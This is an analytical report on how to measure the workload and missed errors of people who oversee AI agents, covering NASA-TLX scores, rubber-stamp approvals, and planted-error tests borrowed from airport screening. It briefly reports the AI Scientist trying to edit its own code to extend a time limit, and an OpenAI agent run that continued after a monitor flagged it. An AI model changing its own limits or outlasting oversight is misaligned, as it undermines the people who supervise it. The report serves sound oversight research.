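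No study mentioned so far has measured how workload changes as approval becomes a habit. Effort ratings would presumably fall, because the person is reading less. But the approval prompts would still interrupt their other work, so frustration and time pressure could stay high or rise. Someone might then report a fairly high workload while checking almost nothing.

Habitual approvals can also distort systems that learn from them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust. A permission system that learns from past decisions could treat those approvals as a preference and stop asking. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about training, since AI models often learn from human feedback. If tired overseers approve bad work, later models may learn to treat it as good.

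### The "brain fry" survey

In early 2026, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues gave a popular name, "brain fry", to the mental tiredness people feel when they use or supervise AI tools more than their minds can cope with. Their Harvard Business Review article, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, drew on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies.

Workers whose use of AI involved a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those with little oversight, according to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced brain fry. ITPro lists rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% in management. Productivity gains shrank as people used more AI tools at once, which Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains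 why* links to the limits of multitasking.

The size of the differences is hard to judge from percentages. On a scale from 1 to 5, a rise in the average from 3.0 to 3.42 is 14%. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the rise would be from 2.0 to 2.42, or 21%. The percentages also can't be converted into NASA-TLX points, and the NASA-TLX has no item for fatigue.

The survey can't show that oversight caused the strain, either. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the people most at risk were early adopters and those most excited about AI. These people may take on more work of every kind. The definition of brain fry also includes its supposed cause, so anyone who answers "yes" is also blaming their tiredness on AI.

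The biggest gap for safety purposes is in the measurement of errors. Workers with brain fry reported making more mistakes, but people can report only the mistakes they know about. Suppose two reviewers each let 20 bad outputs through in a month, and one later discovers ten of them while the other discovers two. In a survey, the first would appear to make five times as many mistakes, although their miss rates could be identical and the first may be more careful.

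The survey is better evidence about the burden on staff, and employers should take it seriously when people who supervise several agents say they are exhausted.

### Whose job is oversight?

One response to these problems is to rely less on the person. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them what they need to do the job. They believe agents will always need human oversight, because even good ones will sometimes fail, but they object to making it the user's responsibility alone.

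Passi and Singh argue that an overseer can intervene usefully only if they already know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Pause buttons and approval prompts give the overseer a way to intervene but don't meet those other conditions. "A pause button does not help," they write, unless the user can tell when to press it.

One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished results might have had no reason to object. Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when automation works consistently.

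The report recommends that companies that build agents make it easier to trace a result back to the work behind it. It also recommends that employers give overseers time, training, authority and access to records when something goes wrong. Otherwise, users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents, so it offers better evidence of how failures stay hidden than of how often overseers miss them.

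Faas and colleagues put more emphasis on redesigning the overseer's job, noting that someone with the right tools and authority may still be too bored or discouraged to use them. They derived 12 considerations for designing oversight interfaces from their workshops on AI grading and from SMART, a model of good work which says that jobs should be stimulating, let people use and develop their skills, give them some control, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. Workshop participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, understand how the AI reached its decisions, make a meaningful contribution, and talk to other overseers.

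The NASA-TLX mostly covers the last part of the SMART model, tolerable demands. An overseer could report a comfortable workload in a job that is lonely and pointless. If Faas and colleagues are right that motivation affects how well people check, the score would miss one cause of poor oversight.

A company could combine the two approaches by sharing out responsibility and also making the job better. However, the job-design approach lacks evidence about errors. In the workshops, people disliked checking every test and preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses, review borderline grades or concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Looking for typical weaknesses might well catch more errors than checking everything in a hurry, but concentrating on enjoyable tests could miss the difficult mistakes. An employer would need a count of missed errors to know which of these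 preferences to follow.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to the workplace, where employers would rotate overseers, train them to recognize fatigue and give them regular practice in the skills they need. Workload scores could help managers plan the rotation by showing which shifts people find hardest. Training people to notice fatigue may be less reliable. One of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that when busy, they might not realize they were accepting output mindlessly.

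Mitchell and colleagues, like Passi and Singh, also want agents to include deliberate points of friction, where the user has to stop and think. For example, before an agent deletes a database, it could ask the developer to type the database's name and say whether a backup exists. This step would probably raise ratings for effort and frustration. A company that judged the design by its workload score might remove the only step that made the developer check the deletion.

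## Could a workload score be used as an alarm?

A workload score would make a poor alarm for missed errors. The NASA-TLX has no accepted threshold that separates safe work from unsafe work, and people normally complete it afterward, too late to act on the score during the work. Nor is the score reliably linked to missed errors, since a high score can go with either more misses or fewer. A company might still use scores to choose which sessions to recheck, but it would first have to know whether its own overseers' scores rise or fall when they miss something.

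### Where would the threshold go?

A *redline* is a workload score above which researchers expect performance to become unsafe. Hart described it in 2006 as the point where workload is "not only high, but too high". Few studies had proposed one for the NASA-TLX, and Hart thought one that held across different tasks was still a long way off, because people rate a task relative to other things they have done. Hart suggested that a meta-analysis of the hundreds of existing studies might supply the information needed to set one.

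Two large reviews have since collected scores, and Babaei and colleagues summarize both. Grier (2015) gathered 1,173 overall scores from 237 papers. They ranged from 6.21 to 88.5, and typical scores depended on the type of task and the person's expertise. Hertzum (2021) reviewed 556 papers and found that scores clustered symmetrically around an average of 42, with typical scores depending on the field, technology and region.

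A company could use these figures to check whether its overseers' scores are unusual, but not whether their workload is dangerous. A percentile only measures what share of other scores are lower. A tenth of the jobs in a review would lie above the 90th percentile and half would lie below the median, whether the jobs were all safe or all dangerous.

Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* combined 87 studies, including 37 from real clinical settings, where the average raw score was 63 for nurses and 40 for physicians. If a hospital set a redline of 65, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, as in Hart and Staveland's experiments, the alarm would go off for about 45% of nurses and 7% of physicians. The review contains no evidence that nurses miss more than physicians do. About a quarter of the 23-point gap comes from a single item, self-rated performance, which nurses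 scored at 65 and physicians at 30 on a scale where lower is better.

Hertzum argues that workload in healthcare is high enough to make errors more likely. That is plausible, but the review compared workload scores and did not count errors.

Hertzum's percentiles also describe the averages of whole studies, which vary less than individual scores. A study averaging 70 is at the 80th percentile for real clinical settings, but with the same standard deviation of 17, about a third of nurses would score above 70. A manager who looked up one nurse's score in the table would therefore think it more extreme than it is. Laboratory scores don't transfer well either, since they averaged 42, compared with 49 in real settings.

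Some researchers have set cut-offs anyway, but they disagree. In *Factors influencing fatigue, mental workload and burnout among Chinese health care workers*, a score of 55 is "moderate", 61 to 80 is "high", and anything above 80 is "intolerable". In *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot*, 55 is "high" and even 30 is "rather high". A score of 55 is also "high" in *From construction machines to remote construction robots*, a test of a remotely controlled crane, where the cut-off is 50.

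*Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk* classifies nurses who score 65 or higher as having "high mental workload risk", because an earlier meta-analysis found that nurses average 65.24. A cut-off near the average will label roughly half of a typical group as high-risk, regardless of what happens to their patients.

An older questionnaire, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), comes closer to having a real redline. People use it to rate time load, mental effort and stress, each at one of three levels. In the late 1980s, researchers reviewed earlier experiments, mostly with laboratory tasks, and proposed a redline of 40, plus or minus 10. Other researchers later estimated a redline from an air-to-ground combat task with an objective performance standard, and it fell within that range.

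So researchers can find a redline by measuring performance directly in the kind of work they care about. But the SWAT figure doesn't apply to the NASA-TLX, which has different items and scoring. More than half of the studies in Hertzum's larger review would be above a threshold of 40. The SWAT redline also marks only overload, so a developer who has stopped reading commands would be well below it.

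### Pass marks in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power

No aviation, space or nuclear standard seems to set a pass mark on the NASA-TLX, although Hart reports that people recommend the questionnaire for certifying aircraft and for nuclear control rooms. NASA's technical brief *Cognitive Workload* (2023) lists it and the Bedford scale as tools for judging whether someone can take in all the information and complete every action in time. According to the brief, both overload and underload can make people overlook important information, which is a good reason not to rely on an upper limit alone.

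NASA sets pass marks on other questionnaires. Its spaceflight standard requires crew interfaces to average at least 85 on the NASA Modified System Usability Scale, which measures how easy a system is to use. NASA has also set workload limits for spacecraft crews on the Bedford scale. Raters using that scale answer questions such as whether the workload was tolerable, so their ratings already include a judgment about what is acceptable. The NASA-TLX records only how high each kind of demand was, so someone else must decide what level is acceptable.

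Engineers use pass marks like these to help decide whether to accept a design after a group of people has tested it, so an unusual rating from one tired person hardly matters. An alarm is also harder to get right, because it has to be correct about one person in one session.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has run a series of simulated control-room experiments and reanalyzed them to find out how sensitive different workload measures are. Regulators would need to know this before they could justify a limit on any of the measures.

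### The rating comes after the work

A developer who fills in the questionnaire at the end of an afternoon has already approved any mistakes they missed. A high score could still prompt a colleague to review the session. That would help if the mistake was a code change that hasn't reached customers yet, but not if it was a deleted database.

A single rating also compresses a whole session into one number. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy, who distinguish a person's workload at each moment from its *peak*, its *average* and its *accumulated* total. Take a developer whose workload is 20 for 50 minutes and 80 for the remaining 10:

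Average = (50 × 20 + 10 × 80) ÷ 60 = 1,800 ÷ 60 = **30**

The peak is 80. A second, identical hour would double the accumulated workload but leave the peak and the average unchanged. Xie and Salvendy argue that people's ratings reflect all three quantities, but nobody knows in what proportions. If the developer marks 50, the score is far from both the average and the peak, and a colleague with a steady workload of 50 might also mark 50. An alarm based on the score would then go off for both or for neither, although the developer had ten minutes in which they could easily have missed an error.

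Some researchers have tracked workload while people are working. In *Tracking Workload in the Emergency Department*, observers followed 20 emergency physicians for three hours each and recorded their workload almost continuously, partly from bodily signs of stress. The physicians completed the NASA-TLX only at the end, so the score would have come at least two and a half hours after any mistake made in the first half hour.

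Short ratings during a task can shorten this delay. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, or ISA, a person answers one question on a five-level scale at regular intervals. The reference page *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)* describes air traffic controllers similarly rating their current state when a light comes on at their desk. However, giving ratings can impair the performance they are supposed to protect. The page reports a 1995 comparison in which SWAT, which requires three answers, seemed to disrupt controllers' work more than the single-question ISA.

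A single question may be enough to estimate a person's overall workload, according to research by Hendy and co-workers that Pahr and Di Bartolomeo cite. But an overseer who answers only one question can't report low effort separately from high frustration.

With practice, people can complete the full questionnaire fairly quickly. In *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*, people in a long simulated flight completed the weighted NASA-TLX on a tablet every 20 minutes, taking about 30 seconds each time. An overseer on that schedule would fill in 24 questionnaires in an eight-hour shift. That would take 12 minutes in total, or just over an hour at the 156 seconds per questionnaire that people needed in Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's study.

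If people complete the six ratings and 15 comparisons in 30 seconds, they spend about 1.4 seconds on each answer. People who answer the same questions 24 times a day may start clicking through them, just as developers click through permission prompts.

A workload question that appears while an overseer is studying a suspicious command interrupts the check that matters most. Holding the question until a quiet moment avoids this but misses the busiest periods. An interruption might help a bored overseer, but any reminder to pay attention would do the same.

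### How many misses would the alarm catch?

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 oversight sessions, and an overseer missed a serious error in 50 of them. Workload scores averaged 0.4 standard deviations higher in those 50 sessions than in the 950 safe ones. The 0.4 is invented but reasonable, given how weakly workload scores correlate with performance. The company sets its alarm at the score that 10% of safe sessions exceed.

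Suppose the alarm goes off at a score that 10% of safe sessions exceed. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in sessions with and without a miss, that threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average safe session. The average session with a miss scores 0.40 standard deviations higher than the average safe session, so the threshold is 0.88 above it (1.28 − 0.40), and about 19% of sessions with a miss exceed it. The alarm would catch about 9 of the 50 misses (0.19 × 50), leave about 41 unflagged, and raise 95 false alarms (0.10 × 950). Only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

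Now suppose the overseers missed errors because they had become complacent, so that scores in the 50 bad sessions were 0.4 standard deviations *lower*. The alarm level is then 1.68 standard deviations above the average bad session, and the alarm catches about **2 of the 50**, with the same 95 false alarms. About 2% of the flagged sessions contain a miss, compared with 5% of all sessions, so the alarm directs the company to sessions that are safer than average.

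Lowering the threshold catches more misses but floods the company with false alarms:

| False alarms among 950 safe sessions | Misses caught if they go with higher scores | Misses caught if they go with lower scores | Misses caught by choosing the same share of sessions at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 327 | 25 | 11 | 17 |
| 637 | 40 | 26 | 34 |

An alarm could catch 40 of the 50 misses with only 95 false alarms only if scores in the bad sessions were about 2.1 standard deviations higher than in the others. With a standard deviation of 17 points, that is 36 points, almost as large as the gap between the easy and hard versions of the simulated flight-crew tasks. The difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the example is about 7 points, no more than the effect of switching from paper to a computer.

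The alarm would do even worse if misses were rarer. If only 5 of 1,000 sessions were bad, rather than 50, it would catch about one of the 5 and raise about 100 false alarms.

The scores would be most useful for choosing which sessions to recheck. Suppose a recheck takes an hour and always reveals a miss if there is one. If misses are more common in sessions with higher scores, finding each one takes the company 11 hours when it follows the alarm, compared with 20 hours when it picks sessions at random. If misses are more common in sessions with lower scores, following the alarm takes about 42 hours per miss. The company can't know which case it is in until it has counted some misses by other means.

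One compromise is to flag both very high and very low scores. If the highest 5% and lowest 5% of safe sessions set off the alarm, it catches about 6 misses in either case. This version is safer, but it is almost useless because choosing sessions at random catches 5.

Comparing each score with the same person's usual score is more promising. If an overseer's scores in safe sessions varied only by the typical error of 7 points implied by the retest, a 7-point rise would be one standard deviation for that person. The alarm would then catch about 19 of the 50 misses, with the same number of false alarms.

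Nineteen is probably too optimistic, because the amount of work also varies between real sessions. Arithmetic on one person's ratings is also unreliable. *The Influence of Separate and Combined Exercise and Foreign Language Acquisition*, a study of learning, cites research suggesting that differences in points are meaningful for groups, but that an individual's ratings can only be ranked from lower to higher. If the overseer was already complacent when the company recorded their usual score, later scores that reflected complacency would look normal.

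### Estimating the score without asking

Software that estimated workload from what people do could avoid both the delay and the interruption. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson tried this in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, using data from ten pilots. Each pilot supervised 12 simulated delivery drones in four trials of about 15 minutes each, rerouting them around temporary no-fly zones. Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots spoke their commands to a researcher, who carried them out. They completed the NASA-TLX after each trial.

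The researchers trained a model to predict whether a rating would be above or below the group's median. Its inputs included how many route changes the pilot sent and how long the first one took. The best versions were right 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand, 66% for temporal demand and 64% for frustration. Guessing would be right about half the time. Ratings of physical demand and performance varied too little to predict.

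These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. Chandarana and colleagues tried every combination of the recorded facts and reported the most accurate one for each rating. They also appear to have divided the data at random rather than by pilot, so the model may have learned the habits of these ten people. They mention real-time use only as future work, suggesting that an overloaded pilot could hand some drones to a colleague.

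The researchers left the trials most relevant to oversight out of the model's data. In those trials, the no-fly zones lay close to high ground and the automation suggested routes that ignored the terrain, so the pilots had to correct the altitude themselves. These suggestions were the closest the experiment came to AI errors that a person has to catch. Because the trials were excluded, the model's accuracy does not show whether pilots caught them.

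*Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast workload before anyone has done the task. In the study, 162 people, 54 per task, wrote emails, shopped on a website or questioned a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did basic, more complex and badly presented versions of their task, and gave raw TLX ratings after each. AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the ratings. The estimates were closest to people's ratings when the researchers told the agent to imagine being a person and had it do the task before estimating.

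Converted to the usual scale of 0 to 100, the average scores were:

| Task | Rater | Basic | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| | AI agents | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| | AI agents | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| | AI agents | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agents rated both altered versions as more demanding than the basic one. But in the email and website tasks, they ranked the two altered versions in the opposite order from people. People's ratings of the two differed slightly for the emails and clearly for the website, where the badly presented version hid item names until the shopper pointed at them. The agents tended to overlook that annoyance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 showed the same reversal in the email task.

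Kuo and colleagues report a correlation of .83 between human and AI ratings in the chatbot task. They calculated it from the average of each of the six ratings in each version, so some of the agreement may come from simple facts, such as the low physical effort of typing to a chatbot. The correlation doesn't show that an agent could forecast a particular person's score on a particular day. Adjusting the agents' numbers to the human scale brought them closer to people's averages, but such a simple adjustment can't correct a reversed order.

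The experiment also can't show whether forecasts would reveal poor performance, because the researchers discarded 26 submissions that did not show genuine effort. Reasons for discarding a submission included buying the wrong items in more than one version of the website task, or getting more than a third of the mystery questions wrong. This is a sensible way to get careful ratings, but it excludes people who make many mistakes, and an alarm would need to find those people.

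Kuo and colleagues intend the method for improving designs before testing them on people, and it may work well for that. They also imagine a coding agent that keeps revising software to lower the predicted workload for its users. This would suit a shopping site better than a permission prompt that is meant to make people stop and read.

### A predicted rating is not a predicted error

A perfect prediction of an overseer's rating would be no better as an alarm than the rating. In the example of 1,000 sessions, it would catch 9 misses and raise 95 false alarms. Real predictions would do worse. For example, if a prediction correlated .8 with ratings, and ratings correlated .2 with misses, the prediction would correlate only about .8 × .2 = .16 with misses, unless it also picked up signs of trouble that the ratings leave out.

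An estimated workload rating might pick up signs that a pilot is having difficulty. A pilot who takes unusually long to send the first route change may be struggling, whatever they report on the questionnaire. But in that case the company would do better to test whether response time predicts errors than to use it to estimate a rating.

Research on bodily signals often has the same gap. In *Cognitive Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers Based on mRMR*, 41 people rated four simulated traffic scenarios on the NASA-TLX. Researchers used the scores to characterize the workload in each scenario, then tried to detect that workload from brain activity. A detector built this way can learn which brain activity accompanies a busy scenario, but it has no examples of missed conflicts between aircraft to learn from.

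In *Perceived Workload and an Automated Workload Alert System*, Forsyth, Hawthorne and colleagues (2018) compared an emergency department's staffing alert with how heavy its clinicians felt their workload was. Strong agreement between the two would justify calling in more staff to relieve the clinicians, but it would not show that the alert goes off when patients are at greater risk.

### When scores have consequences

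Nearly all the scores in this field come from research, where people lose nothing by answering honestly. An alarm would give overseers reasons to change their answers. Some would overstate their workload if a score above 65 earned them a break, or understate it if that score made a manager doubt that the overseer could cope. A small change would be enough, since someone with a raw score of 68 could get below 65 by marking just one of the six ratings 20 points lower.

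People may also avoid very low scores because, as Matthews and colleagues observed, a low workload rating at work can look like an admission of slacking. An overseer who had nothing to do all afternoon might therefore report a score of 40. If busy people also understated their workload, most scores would end up in the middle. The alarm would then go off less often, and the company might mistake the change in reporting for better oversight.

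The performance rating would be especially easy to distort. In Hertzum's healthcare studies, nurses on average rated their own performance closer to poor than to good. They would have much less reason to admit this on a form their hospital used to decide promotions.

NASA takes a related precaution with its usability scale. It tells people who run tests not to discuss passing scores with participants, and to ask about extreme or surprising ratings afterwards. A company could also ask its overseers about such ratings. Keeping the passing scores from them would be harder, because people who fill in the same form every day would soon learn which answers prompt a manager to respond.

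Collecting the scores anonymously would remove most of the reason to misreport. A company could still use the scores to compare shifts or interfaces, but it would no longer know whose work to recheck.

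## What should be measured alongside workload?

A workload score measures how demanding the work felt to the overseer, so a company that wants to know how many errors its overseers miss has to count them separately. The most direct way is to plant *seeded errors*, which are known errors hidden among an overseer's ordinary work, and calculate the share that the overseer missed. Other measures can then help explain why the overseer missed them.

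### How airports test their screeners

Many airports test baggage screeners with *threat image projection* (TIP), which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report that airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. The system records each fictional item as a hit or a miss.

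Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' hit rates reflected real differences between them. That is enough to compare groups, but for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

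The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item, so TIP hit rates are informative about real detection. But hit rates were higher for fictional items than for real ones, so a screener's TIP hit rate probably overstates the share of real items they catch. TIP is therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

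TIP can also show when performance starts to slip, which a questionnaire at the end of a shift cannot. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research center CASRA, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate fell after ten minutes when workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster as the shift went on.

### Where planted threats can mislead

Planted threats don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images, and 34% looked unrealistic in some way. Some items seemed to float or pass through other objects. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the item among loose things in a tray, but only 8% of those with the item in a bag.

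Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. Similarly, a developer could spot a planted command because it names a folder the project doesn't have. One check is to compare how people respond to planted and real errors. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a plan to do this for US airports by recording hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for both planted and real threats. A company could reuse dangerous commands that its agents have proposed.

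Knowing about the tests can also change how people work. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional item. A developer who gets used to planted commands might make the worse mistake of dismissing a real danger as another test.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. Airports want this effect because real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise stop expecting them. But it means TIP improves the performance it measures. If a company planted errors for a month and then stopped, its overseers' miss rate could rise again.

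The airport's data also didn't include false alarms, which matter because a screener who flagged every bag would have a perfect hit rate. The system recorded only the total number of bags screeners rejected, and they reject many for other reasons, such as oversized liquids.

### Planted errors in AI output

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the companies building the most advanced AI plant flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, in the work of their internal AI agents. Each company would then report the share of these seeded errors that got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers. Outside testers have done this with AI monitors, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested a different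 job, approving prompts during a coding session.

Such a test would be slow because people review so few records. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agent activity a week. If the company planted flaws in 2.9% of them, the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the whole team would need about 69 weeks to review 100 planted flaws. Planting flaws more often would be faster, but reviewers would come to expect them.

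*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that human review of AI decisions is meaningful. The guidance gives no results from such exercises.

In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos by changing some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos themselves on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

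The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores, so they missed more than half of the errors. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the scores that were wrong by two points and 55% of those that were wrong by four. A single miss rate therefore means little unless we know how obvious the errors were.

These conditions made the task easier for the experts, who already had their own scores to compare with the AI's. The researchers had also altered 34 of the 120 AI scores, or 28%, a far higher rate than airports use. They later discarded eight of the altered scores as invalid tests, for example because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score. A company should check its planted errors this carefully before using them to judge anyone.

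Two projects that tested AI reviewers also offer lessons for testing human overseers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and every system missed the same seven. In all seven, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Tests of human overseers should therefore include omissions, such as a missing backup step. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms, and planted subtle, clear and blatant errors. It spread these errors over three copies so that no copy had an unnatural number.

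A company can also count real errors that people discover after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a person reviewed each AI output, what defects it had, and whether someone found them during review, before release or after release. Nobody has to invent these errors, so realism isn't a problem. But the count leaves out undiscovered defects and can take months to build up.

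### Spare attention

An overseer may miss things because they have no attention to spare, which a count of misses doesn't show. Slow responses to an added signal can reveal this, as when White and colleagues had students press a button each time a small motor vibrated. In the standard version, called the *detection response task*, the signal can also be a tone or a light.

In *Automated driving reduces perceived workload*, Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) measured how quickly 16 drivers on Dutch highways responded to a tone by pressing a button strapped to a finger. The drivers drove a Tesla with and without its automation and completed the raw TLX after each part of the drive. With the automation on, the Tesla owners reported less workload, but drivers responded to the tone more slowly, especially in complex traffic. Stapel and colleagues concluded that drivers underestimate how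 demanding it is to monitor a car attentively.

Other studies don't consistently show this. Seven studies in Vasta and Biondi's review used the test. Two of them, including Stapel and colleagues', found slower responses with automation, and five found no overall difference. In two of those five, responses slowed more over the drive with automation than without it.

Slow responses are also ambiguous. A developer might respond slowly because a suspicious command has their full attention, or because they are drowsy. Vasta and Biondi mention an earlier driving study whose researchers interpreted poorer responses under automation as a sign of *lower* workload. The test's button presses can also interfere with the main task. The 2016 ISO standard for the test advises caution if the main task itself requires about one button press a second or more. Someone clicking rapidly through permission prompts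 could approach that rate.

### Knowing what the agent is doing

An overseer can have spare attention and still not know what is going on. *Situation awareness* means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. To measure it, researchers pause a task without warning, hide the screens and ask questions with checkable answers. They might ask a developer overseeing a coding agent which files it has changed, why it changed them and what it will do next. The score is the share of correct answers, so it doesn't depend on how well informed the developer feels.

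The animated displays that Said and colleagues tested improved clinicians' answers to similar questions and lowered their workload scores. In Onnasch and colleagues' review, however, awareness and workload both tended to fall as automation increased. A lower workload score could therefore mean that a display is clearer or that people are following events less closely.

Pausing to ask questions interrupts the work, and the questions may teach people what to watch. Researchers should choose the moments at random, because pausing at every dangerous command would reveal which commands are dangerous. Good answers also don't guarantee good decisions, since a developer may know exactly what an agent plans to do without realizing that the plan is dangerous.

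### Traces of how people check

Software can record an overseer's behavior without interrupting them. It can log how long each prompt stays open, whether the developer scrolls to the end, and whether they open the script they are about to approve. An eye tracker can also record where they look.

These traces are most useful for spotting changes over time. In a simulator study by Miller and Boyle that Vasta and Biondi review, 48 people drove for 40 minutes on each of three days, some with partial automation and some without. The average length of glances away from the road did not differ overall. But people using automation took longer glances in the last part of the drive than in the first, while manual drivers did not.

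Review time is better at revealing bad checking than good checking. A developer who approves a 40-line script in one second can't have read it, but one who takes two minutes may have been reading it or answering an email. Eye tracking has a similar weakness, because people can look straight at an error without recognizing it.

The records should also include required actions that people didn't take. In *Continuous Cognitive Workload Assessment and Combined Metrics of Performance*, Bracken, Endsley and colleagues (2020) gave people easy, medium and hard versions of the simulated flight-crew tasks. As difficulty rose, people ignored more of the signals that called for a response, but their error rates did not consistently rise. They neglected all the tasks about equally, so a researcher watching only one task would have seen only part of the decline.

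The time it takes to stop a problem after someone notices it is also useful to measure. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A miss rate would not capture this delay, since the incident would count as a successful detection.

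### A study of people who oversee a coding agent

A company could combine these measures in one study. Suppose 40 developers each review commands from an AI agent in eight 40-minute blocks, two a day for four days. Half the blocks have a light load and half a heavy one, in random order. The commands run in a test environment where they can't do damage, and 4% of them are dangerous ones planted on purpose.

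| | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per block | 50 | 150 |
| Time available per command | 48 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Planted dangers per block | 2 | 6 |
| Planted dangers per person, over four blocks | 8 | 24 |
| Planted dangers in the whole study | 320 | 960 |

Every developer works under both loads, so differences in how people use the rating scale largely cancel out. The rate of planted dangers is the same under both loads because rare dangers are harder to spot. If every block had two planted dangers, the rate would be 4% under the light load and 1.3% under the heavy load, and nobody could tell whether people missed more because they were busier or because dangers were rarer.

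The planted commands should range from subtle to blatant, include omissions, and be recognizable from information the developer can open. Each should appear under the light load for 10 of the 40 developers and under the heavy load for the other 30. This matches the numbers in the table and keeps the mix of easy and hard dangers the same under both loads. Experts also need to check the supposedly safe commands, because a developer who objects to one may be right.

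The developers should know that some commands may be planted, but not how many or where. After each block they complete all six raw TLX ratings, then estimate what share of the dangerous commands they caught. They get no feedback until the study ends, because learning about a miss can raise a workload score. Comparing their estimates with their actual catch rates shows whether they know when they are doing badly.

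The researchers then calculate the miss rate and the false alarm rate for each load. Suppose developers catch 75% of the dangers under the light load and 50% under the heavy one, while their false alarm rate falls from 3% to 1%. Signal detection theory provides a measure called *d′* of how well people tell dangerous commands from safe ones:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle:

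- Light load: d′ = 0.67 − (−1.88) = **2.55**
- Heavy load: d′ = 0.00 − (−2.33) = **2.33**

The miss rate has doubled from 25% to 50%, but the developers are only slightly worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Most of the change comes from their greater reluctance to object, perhaps because objecting takes time they don't have. Making it quicker to refuse a command might help more than training. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 3%, d′ would have fallen to 1.88, which would suggest that the developers had become substantially worse at spotting dangerous commands.

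The researchers should check whether a developer's workload score after the first block of the day predicts their misses in the second. A score that correlates only with misses in the same block would come too late to serve as a warning. They should also test each of the six ratings separately, since effort and frustration may move in opposite directions.

If developers missed about half the dangers, the study could estimate the difference in miss rate between the two loads to within about 6 percentage points. One developer's overall miss rate, based on 32 planted dangers, would be uncertain by about 17 points. A company could therefore use the study to judge whether heavy loads are risky, but the results would be a poor basis for deciding whom to retrain. Four days in a test environment also can't show what happens after six months of uneventful approvals.

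### Reading workload and misses together

The NASA-TLX has no general threshold for high workload, so "high" here means high compared with the same person's usual score on similar work. The company has to decide what miss rate is too high, based on how much harm a miss could do.

| Workload | Misses | What it suggests | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
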